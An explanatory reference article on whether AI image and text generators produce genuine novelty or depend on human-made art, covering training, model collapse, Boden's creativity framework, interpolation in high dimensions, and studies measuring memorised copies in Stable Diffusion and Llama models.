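# Can generative models create something new, and do they depend on human-made art?

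## What is the argument that AI generators depend on human art?

A generative model, or generator, is a program trained on a large collection of examples to produce new images, text, music or other works. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, for example, make pictures from written requests, and ChatGPT writes text. People made most of the examples, and there is a long-running dispute about what generators add to that work. In CBS News's *AI artist Refik Anadol uses massive datasets and AI*, the artist Molly Crabapple calls the popular image generators "corporate plagiarism bots". Glenn Lowry, who ran the Museum of Modern Art in New York for three decades, says in the same piece that an AI installation in the museum's lobby turned data about existing objects into objects "never before seen".

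Part of the dispute is over consent and payment, and has gone to court. Another part is the prediction that generators need a continuing supply of human art and will stall or get worse if people make less of it.

### How developers train a generator

The examples used to train a generator are called its training data. For Stable Diffusion, they were about two billion captioned images. The generator consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe that uses them to turn an input into an output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a report on the use of copyrighted works in training, illustrates the idea with a tiny model that predicts a company's sales from its advertising budget. Its two parameters are the baseline level of sales and the extra sales that each dollar of advertising brings. Both start as guesses. A training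 program compares the model's predictions with past sales, adjusts the two numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

Modern generators have billions of parameters, which start as random numbers, but the procedure is much the same. Developers want generalisation, meaning valid outputs that are not copies of training examples. Sometimes they get memorisation instead, where the parameters store a particular example so closely that the generator can reproduce it.

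Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise (like static on an old television) to a picture, then gives the model the noisy version and the caption. The model estimates the noise. Since the program added the noise, it can check the estimate exactly, and it adjusts the model's parameters to make the next estimate more accurate. It does this at many levels of noise, from slight to so heavy that nobody could recognise the picture. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes the result as a set of associations between words and visual features, so that the word "dog" leads to certain arrangements of pixels.

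To produce an image, the program starts from pure noise. The model estimates the noise to remove, guided by the user's caption, and the program removes a little of it. This cycle repeats until an image remains. The program does not consult the training pictures at this stage, so they can influence the result only through the model's parameters. Explaining why this process can produce a picture that was not in the training data requires the mathematics of denoising.

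A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Most readers who see "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of" can guess that "foolishness" comes next, even if they haven't read Dickens. A language model makes a similar prediction by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one of the likelier tokens, partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In training, each adjustment makes the token that came next in the example a little more probable. Developers often train the model further on feedback about its answers, or on problems whose results they can check.

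Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. A dog owner can fine-tune an image generator on photographs of one dog and then ask for pictures of that dog in places it has never been. Synthetic data are training data that a model produced. Developers make some on purpose, such as captions for pictures that lack them or extra examples where real ones are scarce, and they can inspect what they make. Synthetic data also get in by accident when a program that collects material from the web picks up generated pictures, and developers may not know those pictures are there.

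### The four premises

Critics seldom lay the whole argument out in order. The closest thing to a single statement comes from two computer-vision researchers in Barcelona, Porres and Gomez-Villa (2024), in *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice*. They fear that artists will withdraw their work, that fresh data will run out, and that models will train on their own output until an "average" style remains. With what other critics have written, the argument comes to four premises:

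1. Generators only copy or recombine their training examples.
2. New artistic material must therefore come from people.
3. Generators lead people to make less of it.
4. Generators then train more on their own output, which makes them worse.

Mark Knell, an emeritus professor at the Norwegian research institute NIFU, states the first premise most bluntly, writing in *The Creativity Illusion* that AI "does not create; it reorganizes". Crabapple had similarly charged in the 2022 Los Angeles Times op-ed *Beware a world where artists are replaced by robots* that a generator "mashes together" art that took lifetimes to make.

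Copying and recombining are different charges, though, and with recombining it matters what the parts are. Crabapple's example is a request for SpongeBob SquarePants as drawn by the street artist Shepard Fairey. The parts are a cartoon character and a drawing style, not patches cut from pictures, and an art director could ask a human illustrator for the same mixture. For Knell, the parts are the harmonic patterns and rhythmic tropes of a hit song. He also relies on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who defined innovation as the introduction of "new combinations", so even on Knell's account recombining cannot be the fault in itself. He denies that a generator can change the rules of an art form, as Picasso did with Cubism or hip-hop musicians did by treating turntables as instruments.

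The second premise is that generators will keep needing new human art. Crabapple writes that image generators "could not function without" the work of artists. That seems right about how developers built them, but it does not follow that they need new art every year. New material can also come from sources other than art. Refik Anadol, who made the installation that Lowry praised, used 200 million photographs of Earth for one project, with some of the data coming from NASA. Cameras and satellites will keep recording new subjects even if people stop painting. The premise is strongest when applied to new ways of depicting those subjects, which cameras and satellites are less likely to supply. *Dream machine* (2026), on the future of the creative economy, takes the strong view that a machine left to itself "collapses into sameness" and needs human intent to keep it culturally alive.

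The simplest of several arguments for the third premise is that artists will lose income. Crabapple wrote in 2022 that image generators were already good enough for book covers and editorial illustration, her trade's main sources of income, and she expected only "a tiny elite" of illustrators to stay in business. The Copyright Office sees a similar danger for writers, since readers will probably buy fewer human-written romance novels if thousands of generated ones go on sale. The Authors Guild, which has a stake in the matter, holds that the creative professions will not survive unless AI companies pay for licences.

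A less direct argument concerns the people around the artist. The philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) argues in *A note on the threat to art from AI* that most artists come out of a milieu of teachers, critics, dealers and jobbing creatives who never quite made it. If generators take the jobbing work, he argues, art schools lose the students who keep them open. Bertram had at first taken comfort in the thought that a Milton would write whether or not anyone paid him, but he concludes that without this milieu the occasional Milton would be an isolated oddity.

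Porres and Gomez-Villa describe a third route, on which artists work as much as before but hide the results from the programs that gather training data. Even fine-tuning on a neglected style would then have nothing to work with. Their own counts of uploads to art sites showed no clear overall trend, though established artists posted less. (That group consisted of people who had posted before 2022, and some of them were bound to stop.)

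The last premise is that a decline in human art would harm the generators themselves. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which speaks for copyright owners, warns that weaker incentives for human creation will leave future models to train on "an ever-increasing amount of synthetic material". This can lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of accuracy or variety. Porres and Gomez-Villa give the example of Stable Diffusion, which makes mistakes in perspective and shadow that an experienced artist would notice and fix. A later generator that trains on the faulty pictures will entrench the mistakes, and so may beginners who use them to learn drawing.

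This part of the argument does not depend on people making less art. Generators are fast, so the generated share of new material can rise even if artists produce as much as ever. *Model Collapse* (2026) treats the phenomenon as a sign of "a deeper data dependency" on human-made content. That reading goes a little too far without further argument. If models decline when they train on their own output, they need something from outside themselves, but not necessarily human art.

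### Degradation and stagnation

The four premises support two conclusions that critics often conflate: degradation, in which a generator's outputs become worse or less varied, and stagnation, in which the outputs keep their quality but no new styles or subjects enter them. The argument for degradation depends on generators being trained on generated work. Stagnation could occur without any retraining, because the argument for it is that only people supply new material and that they will supply less of it.

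Stagnation and degradation could each happen without the other. If a company never retrained a good generator from 2026, its pictures in 2050 would be just as sharp but still in the same styles. Degradation could happen even while artists kept inventing styles, if developers could not tell the new paintings from generated imitations and trained on both. The generators would then learn the new styles but also draw more and more crooked shadows.

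Some forecasts predict both degradation and a lack of novelty. According to an expert in BBC Science Focus' *AI art's hidden echo chamber is about to implode*, repeated training on generated images is more likely to push generators towards whatever style is already popular than to produce morphed pictures. Individual pictures would not look broken, but the range would shrink and nothing new would come in. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) adds that people living through such a decline may not notice it.

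Generated images can also become more alike without any retraining. The computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal describes an experiment by Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau, who connected an image generator to a captioning program and had each work repeatedly on the other's output. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents as war approached, and ended with an empty formal room. Across varied starting prompts, the images drifted to a few stock themes, such as cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes. As Elgammal (2026) points out in *'Visual elevator music'*, the researchers changed no parameters, so homogenisation came before any training on generated work. The experiment gives less support to his conclusion that cultural stagnation is "already happening", because few people use generators in a closed loop, and he grants that humans who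 captioned and redrew each other's pictures would lose detail too.

Human art might stagnate as well. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that the work of people who rely on generators becomes more alike, and that culture then accumulates improvements more slowly. If so, people could remain the only source of new styles but produce few of them.

### The opposing position

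Existing art does not vanish, and only new or retrained generators would degrade. A finished generator keeps its parameters, and if the developer has published them, as Meta did with its Llama 3 language models, other people can keep using the old version. Old training data can survive too. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds more than 250 billion pages spanning 17 years, many of them older than the current wave of generated text.

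Porres and Gomez-Villa reply, citing earlier experiments, that an archive is not enough and each generation of models needs fresh data. An archive also does little to prevent stagnation. Meta itself told the Copyright Office that a model trained on public-domain books would fail to understand modern customs, language and values.

Developers can also filter what they collect. LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned images, excludes about 90 percent of the roughly 50 billion image-text pairs originally gathered, including tiny images, near-duplicates and pictures that did not match their captions. Quality can make up for quantity to some extent. Researchers at Cornell trained an image generator on roughly 70 million openly licensed images, less than 3 percent of the number used to train Stable Diffusion 2, and reported comparable performance. LAION's filters did not test whether a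 machine had made the picture, so an attractive generated image with an accurate caption would pass. That may be acceptable for preventing degradation, if only bad images cause it. Filtering cannot help much with stagnation, because it only selects from existing images.

Others doubt that people will make less art. The French painter Paul Delaroche saw a photograph in 1840 and declared, "From today, painting is dead!" In *How AI Will Make Art Worse*, the journalist Tim Brinkhof (2026) writes that painters instead turned to what the camera could not do, and that Impressionism and Cubism arose partly from that search. He expects artists to respond to generators in the same way, with work that is more personal, rougher and harder to imitate. If he is right, generators would lead people to develop new styles. He also expects AI eventually to make meaningful art without human input, which contradicts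 the second premise.

A hobbyist who draws webcomics commented under Bertram's essay that thousands of people like him were never going to earn any money from their art anyway. His point answers the argument about income better than it answers the argument about art schools. Elgammal accepts that photography did not end painting but doubts that AI is a parallel case, since no earlier technology summarised, regenerated and ranked cultural works millions of times a day.

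The most fundamental objection is to the first premise. On this view, training extracts regularities that also cover cases the generator was never shown. Danny O'Brien, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2022), said that a file of 4.2 gibibytes could not be a heist of every artwork on the internet, and called it "an amazing summary of what we know about art". The arithmetic partly supports him. Spread over two billion training images, a file of that size allows about two bytes per image, roughly the space of two letters. It cannot be a complete archive, but it could still store some pictures nearly in full. A model can both generalise and memorise because, as the legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Copyright Office cites, explain, the patterns it learns "can be highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between". At the specific end, the pattern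 is the memorised example.

Tracing an output back to its sources may not settle whether generators depend on human art either. Yavuz (2026) reports on work by two MIT researchers on how hard it can be to tie a generated image to any particular source, in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*. An image that blended thousands of works might be as untraceable as one that drew very little on them.

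Mika Hämäläinen, a language technologist at Metropolia University of Applied Sciences, argues that language models can respond to questions that appear nowhere in their training data, and rejects the idea that generators look up their answers in a database. He concedes that image generators stay closer to their training examples. When he wrote, Adobe's Firefly could not produce a wine glass filled to the brim. But Knell has much harder requests in mind, and a generator could learn to draw a full glass without coming close to inventing Cubism.

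## What would count as genuine novelty?

People use "new" in several senses when they argue about generators. An image can be new to the generator, as a full wine glass may be if its examples showed only half-full ones, or a style can be new to everyone, as Cubism was. The best-known distinctions come from cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004). She mainly wants to explain human creativity, but she applies the same terms to computer programs.

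### New to the maker and new in history

Boden calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (for "historical") if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read Macbeth and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare thought of it first, but the girl's remark is still imaginative. Boden argues that psychologists should study P-creativity because they want to know how a person came up with an idea, which doesn't depend on whether someone else had it earlier.

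For a generator, the nearest equivalent of "new to the maker" is "absent from the training data". This is easier to check than for a painter, at least in principle, because a developer can search the training data but nobody can list everything a painter has seen. Being new in history is a stricter test, since a generated picture may match nothing in the training data and still closely resemble a painting outside it.

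Boden adds that the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had been steering the conversation towards sleep and wool. A user's prompt can likewise reduce the credit a generator deserves. Herbelot's *Infinity is not everything* gives the example of a generated picture of a stormtrooper hoovering a beach, and credits the joke to the person who typed the request. That seems right, but the prompt did not specify how a stormtrooper would hold a hoover, so the generator contributed something too.

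### Combination, exploration and transformation

Boden describes three ways of arriving at a creative idea. One, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. For example, cartoonists drew Ken Livingstone, London's first elected mayor, as a newt, and readers got the joke because they knew he was fond of newts.

Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style, which Boden calls a conceptual space. The portraitists in London's Leicester Square, for example, draw new faces every day in much the same manner. Some spaces are so small that people have already tried everything in them, as with the moves in noughts and crosses, but nobody will ever use up the possible sonnets.

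Transformational creativity changes one of the rules that define a style, so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. Boden's clearest example is Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, which broke the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. Chemists then spent many years exploring the compounds that his proposal made conceivable.

If only transformation counted as real creativity, nearly all human artists would fail the test. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, points out that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring. Knell comes close to applying this test when he faults generators for being unable to change the rules of an art form. Boden also thought that combination, though it sounds like the least ambitious of the three, was the hardest for a computer to do well. Any program can put two ideas side by side, but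 choosing a worthwhile pair takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, and in 2009 no program had nearly enough. Generators trained on billions of captioned pictures, or on much of the web, have far more to draw on.

The border between exploring a style and transforming it is vague. Any change to a rule, however trivial, permits something that the old rule did not, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Boden suggests counting small tweaks as exploration, since even amateur painters make them.

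### Why newness is not enough

A program can make a picture by choosing the colour of every pixel at random. A colour image 512 pixels wide and 512 high consists of 786,432 numbers, so the chance that anyone has made the same one before is practically zero. The picture is new in history but worthless. A diffusion model also starts from random noise, and nobody would call it creative if it stopped there.

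Boden defines creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. She compares combining ideas at random to shaking marbles in a bag. Two ideas may come together by chance, but people will keep the result only if they can find an intelligible link between them.

Value is much harder to define than newness. Boden notes that van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production*, a philosophy paper on image generators, reports that theorists of creativity have proposed usefulness, intrinsic merit, economic worth and acceptance by a relevant community as the test, and that some would not require value at all. To resolve this, the paper splits creativity into different senses. In one sense, a system is creative if it produces "new thoughts from old ones", and the image generator DALL-E 2 qualifies because its outputs differ from its training examples. This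 test is too easy to pass to settle much, since a program that shuffled the pixels of a Rembrandt would seem to pass it.

An older kind of image program shows that a picture can be new without being valuable. Karl Sims's graphics program, which Boden describes, made random changes to its own picture-making rules and displayed twelve images at a time. A person picked one or two, and the program bred the next batch from those. Some images bore no visible resemblance to their parents, so the program was breaking rules. But no style lasted, because any random change could add something unrelated. Viewers who tried to steer towards particular colours or shapes soon gave up in frustration. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes in his version and got pictures that he could not have imagined but that still looked like his own work.

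Current generators have some selection built in, because training favours outputs that resemble the examples. In *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity*, the computer scientist Dan Ventura argues that the same training penalises departures from the examples, including good ones. He also notes that the model has no separate step for judging a finished work and discarding it. Developers can add such a step from outside, which works best where a program can check the answer, as with some of the mathematical discoveries that language models have made, but no program can check in the same way whether a strange new painting is good.

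### A five-step scale

As Crabapple's SpongeBob example showed, the force of the complaint that a generator "only recombines" depends on what the parts are. Every English novel recombines the same twenty-six letters, and that doesn't make it unoriginal. A collage recombines whole pieces of pictures, and a novel assembled from other people's paragraphs would usually be considered plagiarism. The complaint becomes more serious as the parts get larger and easier to recognise. According to one theory, diffusion models make mosaics from small patches of their training pictures, which puts the parts somewhere between letters and whole pictures.

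This reference uses a working scale of five steps, which is not a standard one. Each step describes how an output relates to the training data:

1. Copy: the output reproduces a training example exactly or nearly so.
2. Rearranged pieces: recognisable pieces of particular examples appear in a new arrangement.
3. Unseen combination of known features: each feature occurs somewhere in the examples, but never together with the others.
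4. Feature outside the training range: some feature goes beyond anything in the examples, such as a tower with thirty storeys when no example has more than ten.
5. Changed rules: the output breaks a rule that the examples follow and replaces it with another that further works could follow.

The last clause excludes random noise and most of Sims's images from the top step. The scale does not otherwise measure value. A bad poem can be an unseen combination, and a thirty-storey tower may be no more interesting than a ten-storey one.

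Boden's types describe how somebody arrives at an idea, so they do not match these steps exactly. Combination can rearrange pieces or join features not seen together before. Exploration can also take a known feature further than anyone has before, and transformation corresponds to changing the rules.

A collage of magazine photographs counts as rearranged pieces if one looks at the scraps of paper, and as an unseen combination if one cares more about the ideas it brings together. Boden classes the collages of Kurt Schwitters, who used scraps such as tram tickets, as combinational creativity and as new in history. The first painters to glue printed matter onto a canvas arguably changed a rule about what a painting could consist of.

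A new sonnet is easier to classify. It is an unseen combination of known features, because the words, the metre and the fourteen lines are all familiar but nobody has put them together in that way before. If the sonnet only strings together stock phrases, a sceptic might move it to the lower category of rearranged pieces.

Early Cubism is the usual example of changed rules. Picasso and Braque abandoned the convention of showing a subject from one viewpoint, which had dominated Western painting since the fifteenth century. Picasso knew Cézanne's tilted tabletops and had studied African and Iberian sculpture, so a critic could call Cubism a previously unseen combination of existing styles. Changed rules still seems the better description, because Cubism gave other painters a new method as well as a new look.

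An output's category also depends on the training data. If a generator trained on today's web makes a Cubist portrait of a present-day politician, the portrait is at most an unseen combination. If a generator trained only on paintings finished before 1907 made a face in the same style, that would be a case of changed rules.

Herbelot would deny that a generator could ever get that far. She distinguishes a new instance of an existing type, like the next glass bottle off a production line, from a new type of thing, like the first car. A grammar can generate infinitely many sentences without producing any new grammar, and she argues that a trained network is limited in the same way. It has learned a fixed set of features, which she pictures as the edges of a box, and all of the infinitely many outputs it can produce lie inside that box.

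The weak point in this argument is that a fixed set of possibilities can be very large. The set of all possible arrangements of pixels is fixed, yet it contains a photograph of every Cubist painting. Fixed features do limit what a generator can represent, but they don't by themselves show that it can't produce a particular style. To find that out, researchers have to test what a trained generator produces.

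### Interpolation and extrapolation

Sceptics also argue, in mathematical terms, that generators can interpolate but cannot extrapolate. Someone who measured a tree at ages five and ten can interpolate its height at seven. Estimating its height at twenty is extrapolation, which is riskier.

With more than one measurement, interpolation is usually defined using the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data. If each example has two measurements, it can be plotted as a pin in a board, and the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the pins. A new point inside or on the band is interpolation, and a point outside it is extrapolation. The same definition applies to an image, which has hundreds of thousands of measurements, one for each colour value of each pixel.

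Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new points almost never fall inside the hull once there are more than about a hundred dimensions. They start from an older theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball. When the number of dimensions, *d*, is large, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* examples. For 100 dimensions, that is roughly 11 trillion. Stable Diffusion's two billion training images would be enough for about 74 dimensions, but a 512-by-512 colour image has 786,432.

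This is because nearly all of a shape's volume lies close to its surface in high dimensions, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. If an orange's peel takes up the outer 5 percent of its radius, it makes up about 14 percent of the volume. In a 100-dimensional orange, it would make up over 99 percent. A new point will therefore almost certainly land in the peel, where there are unlikely to be enough examples to enclose it.

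Balestriero and colleagues also tested image collections, including ImageNet, because real pictures are not scattered evenly through a ball. They took a million training photographs and 100,000 new ones from ImageNet and described each by features that a trained network had computed. With ten of these features, chosen at random, 90 percent of the new photographs fell inside the hull. With twenty features, 26 percent did, and with thirty, 1 percent.

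By this definition, almost any program that handles new images successfully is extrapolating, even one that only recognises handwritten digits. That is a good answer to anyone who uses the slogan in its strict mathematical sense, but it does not show that generators are original. A training picture with a little noise added can lie outside the hull although it is plainly a copy, while an equal pixel-by-pixel blend of two training portraits always lies inside. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the definition is a poor guide to how well a model handles new cases, and they call for a better one.

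The answer also depends on which measurements one uses. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) reduced the activity in the last hidden layer of typical networks to the few dimensions that varied substantially, and found that most new examples fell inside the hull. In *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) used 64 learned features and found that new images fell outside the hull, though only to a limited extent. These studies all concern image recognition and similar tasks, so they bear on generators only indirectly.

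Another problem with using the hull to measure novelty is that outputs can fall outside it for different reasons. Suppose the examples are blue squares, red squares and blue circles. If colour and shape are the two measurements, the three kinds of example form a triangle, and a red circle lies outside it. Yet red and circular are both familiar, so only their combination is new. If size were also measured, a circle larger than any in the examples would lie outside the hull too, because its size is beyond their range. It is more informative to say how an output differs from the training data. Researchers call such an output out-of-distribution, but the term is clear only when they specify whether they mean an unseen combination, a value beyond the training range or something else.

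### Product and process

All of the tests so far measure novelty by comparing the output with the examples. Many critics object that originality depends on how a work came about.

The oldest version of this question concerns machines in general. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines often took him by surprise. He pointed out that people can know a program's rules without knowing all their consequences. He also wondered whether anyone could be sure that their own original work had not simply grown from what their teachers taught them.

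Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since dice can surprise people too. Boden's stronger reply is that a program can contain rules for changing its own rules. Her most striking example is an experiment at the University of Sussex in which a program used random variation and selection to evolve electronic circuits. The researchers wanted an oscillator, but the program produced a primitive radio receiver of a kind nobody would have known how to specify. It picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor and worked partly because someone had left a soldering iron plugged in.

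Lovelace's objection fits today's generators less well than it fitted the Analytical Engine, because no programmer writes the rules for drawing a dog. Training sets the parameters that produce the drawing. Critics can restate the objection by replacing the programmer with the artists, and argue that whatever seems original in the output came from the people who made the training examples. This version again depends on the first premise, and on which parts the generator took from those examples.

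Ventura's scale, for example, judges systems by their process. One system might pick a training example at random and output it, while another learns the example and regenerates it from its parameters. The outputs could be identical, but Ventura calls the first process plagiarisation and the second memorisation, which he ranks one step higher. He places current generators further up, at least at generalisation, with some filtering of bad results built in by training. He thinks they have not reached the top step, creation, because they lack perception grounded in the world.

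Listeners can care how music was made even when they cannot hear the difference. The composer David Cope wrote a program called Emmy that produced music in the styles of Bach, Chopin and others. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* recounts that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had a pianist play two mazurkas to an audience at the Eastman School of Music, one by Emmy and a little-known one by Chopin. The audience took Emmy's for the real Chopin. But many people dismissed Emmy's music once they knew a program had composed it, and some refused to listen at all. According to Boden, that was one reason Cope destroyed the program's musical database in 2005.

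In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) gives two reasons for caring about process, one of which is the number of choices a writer makes. A ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt takes only about a hundred. The program fills in the rest by averaging what other writers have done or by imitating one of them. Chiang accepts, though, that someone with fine enough control over a generator could deserve to be called an artist. The film director Bennett Miller, for example, made more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at twenty for an exhibition. But Chiang thinks companies have little reason to build a tool that demands so much work.

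The journalist Matteo Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, replied that artists have often deliberately made few choices. One famous collage was made by dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they landed, and Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. Critics of the Impressionists complained that their canvases took less effort than realistic ones. These examples seriously weaken the idea that counting choices can determine what is art. They are weaker evidence that a generator is creative, since a person decided to drop the paper and keep the result. Wong regards generators as possible tools for artists, not as artists.

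Another critic, Henry Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI was writing poor poetry at the time but saw no proof that the technology itself prevented it from writing better. Chiang's view has changed little. In an interview with the Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he allows that writers might use language models to write about language models, but expects this to remain a niche.

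Chiang's other reason is that he thinks art is like a sincere "I'm sorry", which means something however many people have said it before. To him, a work is new because of "the fact that you're the one who is saying it", at a particular moment and out of your own life. A language model has no life to speak from and no intention to communicate, so on this view nothing it produces can be new in the sense that matters. Wong agrees that it lacks intention.

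Chiang's view is coherent, but the predictions of stagnation and degradation depend on a different kind of newness. By his standard, a heartfelt apology in worn-out words is new, while a picture in a style nobody has seen before is not new if no one meant anything by it. He could be right about art even if generators kept producing unfamiliar styles. His claim that programs fill in the missing choices with averages and imitations is relevant to whether they will produce such styles, and researchers can test it by comparing outputs with the training data.

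## How much do generators copy from their training data?

The most direct way to compare a generator's outputs with its training data is to look for copies, the lowest step on the scale. Researchers have found copies in the outputs of both image and text generators. How many they find depends heavily on which generator they test, which works they look for and what they count as a copy.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, where a model's parameters store a training example, from extraction, where the stored example reappears in the model's output. Extracting a long passage shows that the model memorised it. Failing to extract it shows much less, because the model may have memorised text that nobody has found a way to extract, so the number of works extracted is a minimum for the number memorised.

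Memorisation is verbatim if the model can reproduce a training example exactly, and near-verbatim if there are small differences, such as changed punctuation. Exact matching is of little use for pictures, since saving a photograph in another file format can change many of its pixel values.

### Detecting a copied image

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between two pictures as the square root of the average squared difference between their pixel values. Identical pictures score 0, and the maximum is 1. They counted an output as a copy if it came within 0.15 of a training picture. For comparison, fairly heavy compression changes a picture by about 0.02. By that standard, a recognisable image of Barack Obama from Stable Diffusion was not a copy, because the nearest training pictures were more than 0.3 away.

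A fixed limit produces false matches when many pictures look alike. The same team applied a strict limit of 0.05 to images from generators trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and nearly all the supposed copies were blue skies or green landscapes.

The usual remedy is to check whether one training picture is much closer to the output than the rest. The output counts as a copy if *d*₁/*d*₂ is below 1/3, where *d*₁ is its distance to the nearest training picture and *d*₂ its distance to the second nearest. For example, an output at distances of 0.05 and 0.20 counts because its ratio is 0.25, but a blue sky at distances of 0.05 and 0.06 doesn't, because its ratio is about 0.83. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) adopted this threshold because earlier work had found that it agreed well with human judgement, and *Spectral Signatures of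 Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) still uses it.

The ratio test misses a perfect copy if the original picture appears twice in the training data, because the copy is equally close to both and the ratio is about 1. Comparing the nearest picture with the average of the fifty nearest, as Nasr and colleagues did for CIFAR-10, makes such misses less likely.

Measuring the distance between whole pictures also misses copied parts. *SolidMark* (2025) distinguishes pixel-level memorisation, where the full image is nearly identical to a training image, from reconstructive memorisation, where an object or person from a training image reappears in an otherwise different picture. Reconstructive memorisation would usually count as rearranged pieces on the five-step scale. Researchers look for it with neural networks that compare pictures by their features and can match the same sofa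 in two different rooms.

### Copies from early image generators

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues used such networks to test an early version of Stable Diffusion in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022). They generated an image from each of 9,000 training captions and searched for matching training images. About 170 images, or 1.88 percent, had similarity scores in the range where the researchers saw a lot of copying. Sometimes the whole scene matched except for one object. Prompts containing the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa from the training data about a fifth of the time.

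The true rate was probably higher, because the search covered only 12 million images, less than 0.6 percent of the training data. But captions taken from the training data may trigger more copying than the prompts people normally write, and not every image above the threshold was a clear copy.

To look for copies of whole pictures, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 images were nearly identical. They then compared the flagged images with the training data. They found 94 copies that fell within a set distance of a training image, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. That is roughly one caption in 3,200, from a sample chosen because it was likely to produce copies.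 Google's Imagen copied more often on the same kind of test, reproducing 23 of 1,000 highly duplicated images.

The two Stable Diffusion results are closer than they look, because Somepalli and colleagues counted an image as copied even if it reproduced only an object or background, which is much easier than reproducing a whole picture. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but copying parts of images seems to have been more common than reproducing whole ones.

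Little of what Nasr and colleagues extracted was art. Photographs of recognisable people made up 58 percent, products for sale 17 percent, and logos and posters 14 percent. But when Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for famous paintings by name, covering about twenty artists, it often reproduced them, with varying accuracy. They also shortened a prompt for Hokusai's *Great Wave* until only the words "painting" and "wave" remained, and the outputs still had a wave shaped like his.

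These generators are several years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The rates do show that the first premise is wrong if it means generators only copy whole works, but they don't measure how much smaller borrowings contribute to an ordinary output.

### Measuring copied text

For text, the standard test takes a passage of 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the next 50. Because of the randomness in choosing tokens, a single attempt can miss a passage that the model produces one time in three. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated the probability of the exact continuation. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

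*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Such products shrink quickly, so a model that gave each correct token a 90 percent chance would reproduce all fifty only about 0.5 percent of the time. A passage counted as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1 percent, which requires a geometric average of about 87 percent per token.

To check whether one chance in a thousand was too low a bar, the researchers ran the test on books published after the models had been trained. In one of these books, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had even one chance in a quadrillion of being reproduced.

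The length of the passage matters as much as the probability. Cooper argues that matches much shorter than fifty tokens, or about 37 words, cannot distinguish memorisation from coincidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the paper Cooper is criticising, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90 percent of some books. It counted runs of five words, pooled over a hundred attempts at each excerpt, and prompted the models with detailed summaries of the excerpts. A phrase like "two cups on the table" can turn up without memorisation. But Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, as genuine memorisation.

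### Books inside language models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They started a new test passage about every ten characters, then calculated how much of each book fell within at least one continuation that the model could reproduce with a given probability.

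Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The exceptions were extreme, as their results for the first Harry Potter book and for Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* show:

| Model | Book | Share reproducible with at least 1% probability | Share reproducible with at least 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.12% |
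| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.26% |

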